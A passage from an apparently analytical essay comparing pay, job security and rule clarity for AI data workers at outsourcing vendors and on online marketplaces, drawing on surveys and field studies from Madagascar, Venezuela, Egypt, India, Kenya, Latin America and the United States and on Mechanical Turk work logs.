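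Losing the bonus twice produces the highest possible volatility on this measure. If pay always lies between a minimum *m* and a maximum *M*, volatility cannot exceed (*M* − *m*) ÷ (2√(*mM*)), which is 35 per cent when the minimum is half the maximum. So the bonus alone could not make a vendor employee's income as unsteady as that of the largest group of Egyptian marketplace workers. Late payment and short contracts, both of which Tubaro and colleagues found, could make income much more unsteady than the bonus could.

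Late payment also happens on marketplaces. One Egyptian worker said that Clickworker held his earnings from Microsoft's UHRS platform for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and that he then had to wait until the beginning of the month to get them onto his card.

An employee on €110 a month who loses a €55 bonus may be unable to pay the rent. Her basic wage is safe, but she can lose money when a checker rejects her work, much as she would on a marketplace. Whether she can predict this loss depends on how the company calculates the bonus, who sets the targets and whether she can dispute a score, none of which the researchers describe.

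The bonus therefore weakens the claim that vendor pay is steady, but not the claim that it is steadier than marketplace pay, though how much steadier is unknown.

### Venezuela: the lowest-paid tasks and a quota

Venezuela had almost no outsourcing industry that data work could become part of. Computing services made up only 0.02 per cent of its exports between 2005 and 2010. After the economy collapsed in the mid-2010s, many educated Venezuelans joined international platforms to earn dollars.

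Whether pay is steady depends partly on its currency, so Venezuela is an awkward example of unsteady pay. Casilli and colleagues note that platforms gave Venezuelan workers higher and more stable incomes than local jobs did, because local wages lost value so quickly. A worker whose dollar earnings doubled one month and halved the next could still be better off than a neighbour with a regular salary in bolívares. Malagasy employees had regular wages, but inflation was eroding them.

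Venezuelans often did the lowest-paid tasks. Some clicked "like" on social media posts or wrote reviews. Others solved captchas, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. A worker who solved one every ten seconds would earn 18 to 54 cents an hour. Better-paid tasks could be risky. Workers received $3 to $5 for a set of selfies to train face recognition, and worried about what else companies might do with the pictures.

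Many Venezuelan workers had old computers, slow connections and frequent power cuts, so they could not do better tasks that needed a fast machine. They were also more likely to make mistakes, and they might not be paid for work that contained them.

When Tubaro and colleagues carried out their interviews, one platform gave Venezuelans access to only 10 per cent of the tasks in international projects. It wanted a more diverse set of workers and hoped to limit what it considered unsatisfactory work from Venezuela. Slower workers found that the tasks had run out before they could submit anything, which drove some of them off the platform. The quota was temporary, and the researchers saw nothing like it elsewhere in Latin America.

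The quota shows that a marketplace can suddenly reduce people's work for reasons unrelated to their individual performance. A careful worker with a good computer faced the same limit as everyone else in the country. Tubaro and colleagues attribute the quality problems mostly to bad infrastructure, not lack of skill. In Madagascar the vendor supplies the computer and the connection, so some of the Venezuelan work that platforms judged poor may have resulted from leaving workers to provide their own equipment.

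To get around these obstacles, workers programmed keyboard shortcuts, wrote scripts to evade the quota and used virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, to pass as residents of other countries. Some of this broke the platforms' rules, and workers could lose their accounts for it. Many believed that Colombians were paid more for the same tasks. Complaining took so much work that workers sometimes gave up on reporting even technical faults.

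### Who explains the rules when there is no manager

Venezuelan workers on these platforms were less isolated than the French workers, although neither group had an employer. *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* (Posada, 2022) examines where the Venezuelans got help. Posada interviewed 38 Latin American workers, most of them in Venezuela, between February and August 2021 about three platforms that he calls Tasksource, Workerhub and Clickrating.

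All three serve only selected AI developers, so none is an open marketplace. Tasksource also has coaches who train workers, which makes it closer to an intermediate platform. Workers are independent contractors, and their training and qualifying exams are unpaid.

The platforms' rules were hard to understand and harder to contest. The platforms mixed images that the client had already labelled into the tasks, and excluded workers from a task if their answers did not match the client's. Workers got no explanation and could not appeal. Those who lost their account also lost any earnings they had not yet received. Mario, a worker in a special Tasksource programme that paid by the hour, complained to the moderators when the company failed to count a night's work. They told him to wait, and by that evening they had removed him from the group.

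Workers turned to each other for much of what a vendor's manager would normally provide:

| What workers need | At a vendor in Madagascar | On the platforms Posada studied |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the instructions | Training, supervisors and colleagues | Guides in Spanish that workers write for each other |
| Notice that work is available | The employer assigns it | Automatic alerts in private groups |
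| A computer and internet connection | The company's office | Their own, often with help from family |
| Money they can spend | Wages from a local company, sometimes late | Currency traders whom other workers recommend |
| Someone who can correct a wrong judgement | Perhaps a supervisor | Usually nobody |

The instructions were in English, which most of the interviewees did not know well, so the guides mattered. They explained each task in detail, answered common questions and gave advice on working faster. Such guides can make the rules clearer, but their writers rely on experience to infer what the client wants. If the client changes its standard without telling anyone, the guides stay wrong until enough people have lost access to the task for the change to be noticed.

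Tasks on Clickrating could appear at any hour, and some lasted only a few seconds. Bots in the private groups helped members cope with this schedule by sending them a link when a task appeared. One worker, José, said the shortest tasks were impossible to get without a bot. But the bots did not increase the number of tasks, and members still could not know whether there would be any the next day.

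Workers paid $3 to $5 a month for this information in private Clickrating groups, which also required identity documents and a home address. Administrators checked these against the electoral register to prevent fraud, since members also traded currency. Venezuelans earned an average of $70 a month from data work, according to Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*. The fee would be 4 to 7 per cent of that income, though the average comes from workers on other platforms.

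Families also helped the workers. Some interviewees who were not in any online group learned what the groups were saying from a relative. In one household, two parents and three of their four children took turns on two computers, with the children filling in while the parents cooked or rested. In other households, women who did not work for the platform did most of the cooking, cleaning and childcare. None of the workers lived alone, and in most cases the platform provided most or all of the household's income.

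Neighbours played a smaller part in the work itself. Posada's interviewees relied on them mainly for shared services, such as water pumps, when public services failed. But Tubaro and colleagues report that Venezuelans discussed data work with friends and neighbours, so they probably exchanged some advice.

Posada found most of his interviewees through online groups, so his study cannot show how many workers belong to one. But in the questionnaires, Venezuelans joined such groups more than any other nationality in the Latin American sample, probably because they depended on the work. French workers with another job had less reason to join.

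This suggests that clear rules do not come only from vendors. Workers can explain tasks to each other whether or not they share an employer, and the Venezuelans were better connected than the French even though they worked under a similar form of contract. But they could not get steady work or a way to reverse a decision from each other.

### Which tasks go to marketplaces and which to vendors

The fieldwork largely matched what Tubaro and colleagues had expected about where each type of task is done. They found that marketplaces mostly handled preparation, and that verification and impersonation took place mainly at vendors and intermediate platforms.

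They explain this partly by the fact that clients mean different things by quality. A company training a face recognition system may want a large and varied set of images, such as selfies from 10,000 different people in different lighting. A marketplace can supply these quickly, but an office with 40 employees cannot. A company that wants someone to check its product's answers needs accuracy and consistency, which are easier to get from a trained team that can discuss difficult cases.

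Confidentiality is the other reason, and some clients also want to hide how much of the work people are doing. Several French retail chains, for example, had installed "smart" cameras that were supposed to recognise suspected shoplifting automatically and alert security guards. Workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo were watching the images and detecting the suspicious behaviour themselves. Clément Le Ludec, Maxime Cornet and Antonio Casilli first described the case in 2023.

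A client like this has strong reasons to use a vendor. It needs people who will work while the shops are open and keep the work secret, because its customers think they have bought software. Tubaro and colleagues argue that vendors offer workers more secure contracts in return for discretion. Workers on such a project may therefore know their shifts well in advance. They could also lose their jobs for reasons they can't control, if the client improves its software or loses its customers because the arrangement becomes public.

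*Who makes the images legible?* studies two other surveillance systems, one for shops and one for public spaces, and concludes that such systems always need human workers. Some label the images that train the model, while others interpret the alerts it produces. In *Big Foreman Is Watching You*, the journalist Pouré (2025) followed the industry from France to Madagascar and met people there who had labelled images for the French company Veesion. Tubaro and colleagues do not name the company in their case, and labelling images to train software is a different job from secretly doing its work.

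Tasks and suppliers match less closely than the summary suggests. In Madagascar, the researchers found verification only in formal companies but impersonation in informal ones too. Since informal businesses do not officially employ anyone, this suggests that discretion does not always require secure contracts. Vendors also do some preparation work that involves sensitive data, such as updating maps for military use. The sensitivity of the material seems to predict the choice of supplier better than the stage of AI production does.

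Much of this evidence also comes from people with a commercial interest. Managers in Madagascar and Egypt emphasised, as they would to a client, that their work was better than a marketplace's. The researchers did not compare the accuracy of the two kinds of work.

### How much the form of the chain explains

Tubaro and colleagues say their data do not allow strict comparisons between countries. They used different methods in each country, chose the countries for their differences, and tried to study what could best be observed in each.

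They arrange the three cases by how close workers are, geographically and culturally, to the companies that build AI, and by how embedded those workers are in lasting relationships.

| | Mostly arm's-length ties | Mostly embedded ties |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to AI companies** | France | No main case |
| **Far from AI companies** | Venezuela | Madagascar |

The studies don't cover, for example, vendor employees in France doing the same tasks as the workers on FouleFactory. Without such a group, the best comparison for the effect of embedded ties is between Madagascar and Venezuela, but workers in those countries also differ in language, currency, clients and tasks. A difference in pay between a Malagasy employee labelling data for a French start-up and a Venezuelan solving captchas could therefore have many causes.

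Local conditions partly determine whether data work goes through vendors or marketplaces. Madagascar has vendors because home internet is expensive, many graduates speak French, and an export industry with tax advantages already existed. Venezuela has marketplace workers because it had no such industry and people needed dollars. If a developer moved its Venezuelan work to a new vendor in Caracas, the vendor would face the same power cuts and inflation, and its staff might not get the conditions the researchers saw in Antananarivo.

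Egypt has both vendors and marketplace workers, but the researchers interviewed only managers at the vendors, and the later survey covered only platform workers, so the two groups of workers can't be compared directly. The managers described companies serving clients in China and the Gulf, some of which hired mostly young unmarried women for two or three years. These jobs lasted much longer than a marketplace task, but the researchers did not ask the employees whether they were paid on time.

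The study supports some of the theory's predictions better than others. The evidence is strongest for access to colleagues, which the researchers saw in Madagascar and heard was lacking in France. The evidence for steadier pay comes from workers' and managers' accounts, without monthly figures. Projects that last for years give some support to the prediction of more predictable workflows, but the short contracts count against it.

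The claim that managed vendors give workers clearer rules has the least support. The researchers did not measure whether vendor employees understood their instructions better, received more consistent judgements or won more disputes. They infer clearer rules from training, supervision and contact with colleagues. These should help, but employees could also get contradictory instructions from a local supervisor and a French client. A direct test would show workers in both settings the same ambiguous images, ask them what the client wants, and compare their answers with the client's.

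The fieldwork also predates the large demand that chatbots created for people to write and rank answers. The French interviews date from 2018 and 2019, and the rest ended in 2022. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) describes content moderation and data annotation as having shifted to the Global South, and to Africa in particular. Outsourcing companies in Madagascar were still labelling data in October 2025, according to En-Contact's *In Madagascar, call centre activity partly spared by protesters* (2025). It is unclear whether their staff now have longer contracts or more reliable pay than in 2022.

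## Surveys of workers in India, Kenya, Latin America and the United States

The field studies looked at vendors in Madagascar and marketplaces in Venezuela, so the country changed along with the form of the chain. Surveys can separate the two. Marketplace workers and vendor employees in the same country share a currency, labour law and cost of living, so differences between them are more likely to come from the form of the chain. Workers who use the same marketplace in different countries face the same platform rules in different circumstances. Researchers have made both kinds of comparison, though mostly with small samples.

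### Marketplace and vendor pay in India and Kenya

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, began by studying platforms. Its researchers questioned workers on microtask platforms around the world in 2017, and the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook 2021* (2021) drew on surveys and interviews with 12,000 workers in 100 countries, including taxi drivers and couriers. In 2022 the ILO surveyed people doing AI data work in India and Kenya, both on microtask platforms and at vendors. Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024), in *Development of AI*, published these hourly earnings in US dollars:

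| | Marketplace, mean | Marketplace, median | Vendor, mean | Vendor, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **India, all** | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| India, men | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| India, women | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| **Kenya, all** | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Kenya, men | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Kenya, women | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A few very high earners can raise mean pay a lot but barely affect the median, which is the pay of the worker in the middle. In India, mean pay was higher on marketplaces, but median pay was higher at vendors. In Kenya, mean pay was equal, but median pay was nearly 40 per cent higher at vendors.

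The Indian figures imply that marketplace pay varied very widely. Marketplace workers averaged $3.70 an hour, but half earned $1.70 or less, so the better-paid half must have averaged at least $5.70. The better-paid half of vendor workers cannot have averaged more than $4.40, even if the other half had earned nothing.

Two groups of ten invented workers with the Indian means and medians show how this can happen:

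- **Marketplace:** $0.50, $0.80, $1.10, $1.40, $1.60, $1.80, $2.20, $3.00, $6.00, $18.60
- **Vendor:** $1.50, $1.60, $1.80, $1.90, $2.00, $2.00, $2.20, $2.50, $2.90, $3.60

Six of the ten marketplace workers earn less than the vendor median of $2.00. Without the top earner, the marketplace mean falls from $3.70 to $2.04, which is below the vendor mean.

The pay advantage of Indian marketplaces also depends on gender. Indian men had lower mean and median earnings on marketplaces than at vendors. Women's mean earnings were twice as high on marketplaces as at vendors, but their medians were the same, so a minority of well-paid women accounts for the high marketplace mean. If the overall mean is a simple average across all workers, women made up roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the marketplace sample. In the ILO's 2017 survey, only about one in four microtask workers in developing countries was a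 woman. A few well-paid projects that recruited Indian women could produce this pattern, but the ILO researchers don't explain it.

*Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (Rani and Williams, 2026) gives a slightly higher mean for Indian marketplaces, $3.90, and the same vendor mean of $2.20. It does not explain why the marketplace figure changed. The change does not affect the argument, because the median matters more to a worker with no special skill who is choosing between a marketplace and a vendor.

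A wide spread in pay between workers does not show that each worker's pay is unsteady. The $18.60 in the invented example could go to the same specialist every week, or it could go to a different lucky worker each week, which would make everyone's pay unsteady. To tell which is happening, researchers have to ask the same people about several months, as the Egyptian survey did.

### Unpaid hours and missing tasks

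Rani, Muhindi and colleagues report in *What if decent work was universal?* that Kenyan marketplace workers averaged $1.30 per paid hour in 2022, or $1.10 per hour when unpaid time is included.

The drop from $1.30 to $1.10 suggests that the average worker did about 11 minutes of unpaid work per paid hour, since $1.30 divided by $1.10 is 1.18. Because the ILO rounded both figures, the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 minutes. In the 2017 survey, the average for developing countries fell from $2.80 to $2.10 when unpaid work was counted, which implies about 20 unpaid minutes per paid hour. Workers estimated these times themselves, whereas some later studies measured them with software.

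Without the adjustment, Kenyan marketplaces would seem to pay 18 per cent more than vendors. The article doesn't mention a similar adjustment for vendor employees, but some Sama workers told Fairwork that they stayed unpaid to correct tasks. An employee with 45 paid hours a week at $1.10 would earn $0.99 an hour if she worked five more hours unpaid. If such overtime was common in 2022, the vendor figures are too high.

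Hourly pay also doesn't show how many hours of work a person can get. Nearly all the Kenyan marketplace workers wanted more work, and about 80 per cent reported a lack of available tasks. For example, at $1.10 an hour, someone who finds 20 hours of marketplace work a week would earn about $95 a month, while a vendor employee working 45 hours a week would earn about $214. The survey reports no monthly earnings, so the real gap is unknown, but the shortage of tasks suggests that equal hourly pay did not mean equal income.

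Data work was the main source of income for 93 per cent of vendor employees, against 67 per cent of marketplace workers. A full-time job leaves little time for another, so vendor employees are more likely than marketplace workers to lose most of their income when a project ends.

### Different tasks in the two groups

Comparing marketplaces and vendors within one country does not remove the selection problem, because clients may still send them different tasks. Rani, Gobel and Dhir attribute the pay gap in India mainly to differences in tasks, although they also write that the tasks in the two settings are similar. Their Indian figures don't show whether task differences explain the gap, because they group all marketplace work under "AI training" but divide vendor work into annotation, content moderation and quality analysis. Among vendor employees, annotators had the highest median pay,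 at $2.40 an hour, and quality analysts the lowest, at $1.80.

In Kenya, "AI training" appears among both marketplace and vendor work. Mean pay for it was $1.10 in both, but the median was $0.80 on marketplaces and $1.10 at vendors, so the typical worker earned more at a vendor. This is the surveys' closest comparison of the same work in both forms, though the category is broad and could include quite different jobs.

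Pay on Kenyan marketplaces varied with the task. Counting unpaid time, workers who mainly did transcription averaged $1.10 an hour and those who mainly moderated content averaged $0.70. Vendor employees usually earned similar amounts whatever their main task was. A vendor that pays the same wage for every task protects its staff from a run of badly paid tasks, which could matter as much as the level of the wage. But its employees may not earn more for harder work.

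The ILO researchers had expected vendors to pay more than marketplaces, because marketplace workers compete with people all over the world. The similar pay in Kenya fits the theory that both groups earn little because they work outside the company building the AI. This is weak evidence, though, because the surveys did not include the AI companies' own annotators.

### What vendor contracts leave out

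Most of the vendor workers in the 2022 surveys received no paid leave or insurance to offset low pay. Rani, Gobel and Dhir attribute this to the workers' contracts. Only a very small proportion were salaried employees with formal contracts. Vendors hired the others on temporary contracts or paid them by the day, the hour or the task, so some vendor workers earned piece rates, as marketplace workers do.

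Rani and Williams, writing about the same ILO surveys, say vendor workers typically had formal contracts. The two accounts are compatible if most workers had written but temporary contracts. Rani and Williams report that many contracts in Kenya lasted only as long as a client's project, and that contracts in both countries often failed to protect workers from arbitrary dismissal or unexplained wage deductions.

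Many vendor workers in India and Kenya had no paid holidays, sick leave or maternity benefits. More than half of those in India had no social security coverage, and few in Kenya had insurance for workplace injuries or retirement. Women were less likely than men to have a formal contract in India but more likely in Kenya.

Data workers at vendors averaged more than 40 hours a week and often worked rotating shifts, including nights. Some content moderators had to process an item every 50 seconds. Rotating shifts can be hard to live with even when they are predictable, which is one reason to treat workflow predictability as only one part of good working conditions.

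Vendor employees can also go unpaid while they wait for work. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* describes vendors placing staff "on the bench", suspending them without pay but keeping them on call. They cannot easily take another job because the vendor might call them back, though it might never do so. This is arguably worse than waiting on a marketplace, where workers can at least look for tasks elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch relied on confidential testimony, which cannot show how common the practice is.

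Rani, Gobel and Dhir found little sign that workers progress to better tasks, although the hopeful theory of value chains predicts that both workers and suppliers will. Many vendors attracted graduates by promising that they would become data scientists. An Indian annotator who had attended a data science training camp realised after three months that labelling images for cars required none of what she had learned. About half of the workers surveyed in India and 40 to 50 per cent of those in Kenya had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but many said that the most important skill in their job was attention to minor details.

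The ILO researchers have published few details of how they did these surveys. Rani, Muhindi and colleagues give a total of 260 workers for Kenya but do not say how many worked for vendors, and Rani, Gobel and Dhir give no sample size for India. So it is hard to know whether a 30-cent difference in the median could be due to chance. A fuller account, the chapter "The human cogs in the AI machine" by Rani, Williams and Gobel, was still forthcoming in May 2026.

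### The same marketplace in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela

Pay for marketplace workers varies widely by region. In the ILO's 2017 survey, workers averaged $4.70 an hour in North America, $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia, and $1.33 in Africa. Tubaro and colleagues, who cite these figures in their article on Latin America, attribute the differences partly to stronger competition among workers in poorer countries and partly to clients who reserve their best-paying tasks for workers in certain countries, most often in North America.

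Tubaro and colleagues then compared Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, using the same questionnaire of more than 100 questions. They ran it on Microworkers and, in Argentina and Venezuela, also on Clickworker. The Argentinian and Venezuelan answers date from 2021 and 2022, and the Brazilian ones from 2023.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |
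| Data work is the main source of income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| Fewer than 10 tasks a month | 66% | 81% | 36% |
| More than 20 tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
| Earnings go mainly on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| Earnings go mainly into savings | 55% | 34% | 24% |

Venezuelans earned the least in dollars but depended most on the work. Their $70 was about half the average Venezuelan wage of $138. Argentinians earned $83 from data work, about a seventh of the $614 that registered employees in Argentina earned on average. A month without tasks might therefore force a Venezuelan to cut back on food, while an Argentinian might only save less.

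Workers limit how much they depend on a marketplace partly because it is unsteady. Tubaro and colleagues found that Argentinians avoided working on platforms full-time because they might not get enough tasks, and because getting paid without losing money on the official exchange rate was complicated. Only 7 per cent of those with a salaried job elsewhere relied on data work as their main income, compared with half of the unemployed. Venezuelans had the same reason to avoid relying on a marketplace, but local wages bought so little that platform work was still the better choice for many.

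In Brazil, nearly 40 per cent of the women surveyed, but only 24 per cent of the men, relied on data work as their main source of income. Women often worked in short intervals during the day, while men tended to log on for longer after their main job. Almost two-thirds of the women were responsible for children. Marketplace work can fit around childcare more easily than a vendor's shifts usually can, so some people may prefer it even if a vendor would pay them more steadily.

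Brazilians had the highest average earnings even though most of them did fewer than ten tasks a month. Earnings varied widely between workers, and 28 per cent said they had not earned enough to spend on anything. One task can take seconds and another an hour, so the number of tasks is a poor measure of the amount of work. Brazilians worked an average of about 15 and a half hours a week, which makes their average pay roughly $1.67 an hour. This estimate is rough because a few people with unusually high earnings or long hours affect both averages.

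Clients' time zones determined when many people worked. More than a quarter of the Brazilians started in the early morning, because new tasks appeared during business hours in the clients' countries. Many Venezuelans also started very early. When it is 9 a.m. in Paris in winter, it is 5 a.m. in São Paulo and 4 a.m. in Caracas. Workers can therefore predict when tasks are likely to appear, but not whether they will get any.

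*From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) describes a Venezuelan mother of two who logs on to Remotasks at 4 a.m. and may find every task taken if she is even 15 minutes late. Mushro surveyed 30 Latin American annotators between May and August 2025, and half of the respondents said they received payment only sometimes or infrequently. The survey is weak evidence because Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, an annotation company, and some questions seem to have had far fewer than 30 answers. With 30 or fewer answers, the reported share of women, 68.8 per cent, is possible only if 11 out of 16 people said they were women.

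The pandemic may have pushed unusual numbers of people in Latin America onto platforms in 2021, so Tubaro and colleagues sent the Microworkers respondents a second questionnaire in 2022. Turnover was high, though lower in Venezuela and especially Argentina than in the rest of Latin America. This suggests that people with better alternatives often leave and that the questionnaires missed some of them. Differences between the countries may also partly reflect timing, since the Brazilian survey came later.

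### Egypt

Egypt's marketplace workers earned even less per month than Venezuela's. According to *Data Work in Egypt*, respondents averaged $58.76 a month in 2024, about 40% of the minimum wage of about $147. They worked on platforms for 12.3 hours a week on average. Nearly half had another job, usually full-time, but three-quarters depended on platform income to pay their bills.

About 49 per cent of the Egyptian respondents had made under $30 in the previous month, so the median was probably just over $30, or around half the mean. Only 4 per cent had made more than $300. Much as on Indian marketplaces, most people earned little and a few earned a lot.

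*Data Work in Egypt* reports average pay of $1.22 an hour and compares it with $4.43, which it gives as the ILO's 2017 average for developing countries. That comparison is misleading because the same publication also gives $4.43 as the average for all 3,500 workers in the ILO's survey, which covered 75 countries, including rich ones. The ILO researchers' averages for developing countries were $2.80 an hour counting only paid time and $2.10 counting unpaid time as well. Egyptian pay in 2024 was below both and close to the $1.33 average for Africa in 2017.

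The most common working hours were 5 a.m. to 9 a.m., as early as in Latin America. These hours would suit Chinese clients but not American ones, because in summer 5 a.m. in Cairo is 10 a.m. in Beijing and 10 p.m. in New York. Clients' time zones may not be the only reason for the early start, since the hours would also suit people who have to leave for another job at nine.

In the Egyptian focus groups, held in 2025, workers complained about unclear fees and hidden costs, and some thought their nationality reduced their pay and their chances of being seen. One participant said that a group of workers had been banned after complaining together about a pay cut. Marketplace workers who learn that complaining can get them banned may stop asking about rules. The focus groups had only 26 participants, recruited through social media, so they can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common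 they are.

### Kenya since the ILO survey

Newer Kenyan surveys are smaller, and none so far clearly compares marketplaces with vendors. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives early results from 57 data workers. WageIndicator, an organisation that collects wage data, designed the survey with the Data Labelers Association, which represents Kenyan data workers. They ran it while workers were losing their jobs after Meta ended its contract with Sama.

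In the month before the survey, men earned an average of 26,107 Kenyan shillings (about $200) from their main platform or vendor, and women earned 21,850 shillings (about $167). At 45 hours a week, $200 a month is about $1.03 an hour, close to the ILO's 2022 figure of $1.10. WageIndicator did not adjust monthly earnings for hours, so the similarity is only suggestive.

After adjustment for hours, 94 per cent of the women surveyed and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, although the minimum wage did not legally cover their work. The women therefore probably earned less per month at least partly because they had fewer paid hours. They also worked an average of 20 unpaid hours a month on activities such as looking for tasks. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, or about 53 a week.

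WageIndicator also compared earnings with its Living Tariff, an estimate of what self-employed workers need after paying for expenses such as insurance, power and internet access. Two in ten men and no women reached it. The Living Tariff suits marketplace workers better than the minimum wage does, because they pay for their own workspace and equipment, which a vendor normally provides.

Nine in ten respondents worried about their future, including all of those aged 30 or over. The share may be higher than in a normal year because layoffs were happening at the time. The Data Labelers Association also presented it as progress that the vendor CloudFactory had begun offering three- and six-month contracts on new projects. These contracts let workers plan a few months ahead, which is further than they could before.

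WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* describes a project that covers both platforms and vendors and will produce a full report and an online dashboard. Separate figures for the two would be more useful than the combined ones, but with 57 responses, each group would be very small.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports a slightly larger survey of 134 Kenyan data workers, conducted in December 2025 through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective. It has a similar recruitment problem, because people who join a collective may have had worse experiences than other workers or may know more about their rights, and either could affect their answers.

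### American employees who wait for work

Surveys in poorer countries do not show whether strong labour institutions would make vendor work steadier. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Most respondents worked for vendors such as Telus, GlobalLogic and WeLocalize, but some used platforms such as Outlier and Mechanical Turk. Many rated search results or chatbot answers from home.

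The surveyed workers earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Median hourly pay was $21.00 for full-time employees, $20.50 for independent contractors and $14.60 for part-time employees, the largest group. Contractors earned more per hour than part-time employees, but they had no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay, and 56 per cent of them did unpaid training, compared with 25 per cent of employees.

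Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. A worker with the median pay and hours would effectively earn $13.59 an hour if she waited three unpaid hours a week, and $11.76 if she waited eight. The vendor's employees therefore bore some of the cost of gaps in orders, which the employer is supposed to bear.

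An hourly wage can also work like a piece rate. Clients or vendors set an estimated time for each task, and a Telus worker said that the company paid only for that time. If a video took ten minutes to review and the estimate was five, the worker would be paid for five. At $14 an hour, a rate Telus workers reported, that would come to $7 for each hour worked. Of the 69 per cent of respondents who had to meet such estimates, more than half said the estimates were often too short for accurate work.

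One project can involve several kinds of employer. GlobalLogic employs some of the people who work on Google's products and hires others through at least seven subcontractors. The subcontractors' workers often get no paid holidays, and some get no paid sick leave, though they may do work similar to that of GlobalLogic's own employees. The union and TechEquity suggest that GlobalLogic uses this arrangement to make subcontractors compete on labour costs. If so, it creates the same kind of competition among its subcontractors that AI developers create among vendors.

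Only 14 per cent of respondents said that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50 per cent found them somewhat unclear and 36 per cent very unclear. These answers are some of the most direct survey evidence on rule clarity at vendors, and they suggest that employment by a vendor is not enough to make rules clear. They don't show whether rules are clearer at vendors than on marketplaces, because the survey had few marketplace workers and the published answers on clarity are not separated by type of employer.

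Just 15 per cent of respondents thought their training was highly effective. The survey counts 87 per cent as regularly receiving tasks they had not been trained to do, but this includes people who said it happened only sometimes. Forty-six per cent faced it at least several times a week. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the company expected 97 per cent accuracy, though the documents she worked from did not cover many of the AI answers she had to rate.

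Respondents were probably unhappier than most data workers. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then spread it through social media and worker networks, and people with complaints have more reason to respond. Some figures are also slightly inconsistent, such as the figure for independent contractors, which is 19 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the finding that unpaid waiting and unclear standards exist at large American vendors.

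Workers who lost access to tasks had trouble finding out why. Thirty-one per cent of respondents had been suspended at some point, and 88 per cent of those received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker was suspended in February for allegedly breaking community guidelines, and got what looked like an automatic reply from support. The worker had no formal way to appeal, but wrote to a manager they knew at the company, who got the account restored three months after the suspension.

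## Work logs and experiments on marketplaces

Workers who do dozens of half-minute tasks a day, and look for new ones in between, have trouble remembering for a survey how they spent their time. A browser extension can instead record when a worker accepts a task, when she submits it and what it pays. Two studies used such logs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, one covering 2014 to 2017 and the other a week of the COVID-19 pandemic. Their dollar figures are out of date, and researchers can't repeat the studies there because Amazon has closed the marketplace.

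### From timestamps to hourly pay

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used logs of 3.8 million tasks from 2,676 workers. The workers had chosen to install an extension that showed them the hourly rate of tasks. The researchers left out the shortest and longest 5 per cent of task times, since some workers use scripts and others forget they have a task open.

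Dividing a task's pay by the time between accepting and submitting it gives a misleading hourly rate. Many workers accept several tasks at once, so that nobody else can take them, and then do them one by one. Adding up the times then counts some minutes more than once. This method also leaves out the time workers lose between tasks.

Suppose a worker accepts three tasks at 10:00 and submits them at 10:02, 10:04 and 10:06. She accepts a fourth 40 seconds later and finishes it in two minutes. Each task pays 10 cents. Hara and colleagues used three ways of counting time, which give different results for this invented worker:

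| Method | Time counted | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the time for each task separately | 14 min | $1.71 |
| Count overlapping time only once | 8 min | $3.00 |
| Count overlapping time once, and include gaps of up to a minute | 8 min 40 s | $2.77 |

The choice of method made less difference in the real data, where the median worker earned $1.77, $2.11 or $1.99 an hour. About 4 per cent of workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

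Most people in the sample were casual users. The median worker's log covered about six hours of work and $11.90 of earnings, while one person completed more than 107,000 tasks. The researchers suspect that very experienced workers had little interest in the extension, which would make typical earnings look too low. The logs don't record where workers lived, and $2 an hour is worth much more in India than in the United States.

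### Pay differences within one marketplace

Clients on Mechanical Turk paid an average of $11.58 an hour, far more than the typical worker earned. That average counts every client equally, including thousands who posted a single task, but a few clients posted very large numbers of low-paid tasks. One client accounted for more than a tenth of all the tasks in the logs.

Pay also depended heavily on the type of task. The median was $1.13 an hour for transcribing images and $10.30 for evaluating videos. Hara and colleagues grouped tasks by the words in their titles and descriptions, so the categories are rough, but each of these two contained tens of thousands of tasks.

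The pay gap between these two kinds of task, on the same platform and under the same rules, is far larger than the gap in median pay between Kenyan marketplaces and vendors in the ILO's survey. A modest difference in which tasks clients send to vendors could therefore produce the whole Kenyan gap, or hide a bigger one.

Tasks with higher advertised rewards tended to pay more per hour. A statistical model fitted to the logs predicted hourly pay of $2.06 for a task with a one-cent reward and $8.84 for a task with a one-dollar reward. But the reward explained only 18 per cent of the variation in hourly pay, so a worker who chose tasks by their reward would often choose badly. Researchers built *TurkScanner* (2019), another browser extension, to predict a task's hourly wage from the times that earlier workers took. Such predictions can help workers judge pay before accepting a task, but they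 don't show whether any tasks will be available the next day.

### How much time goes unpaid

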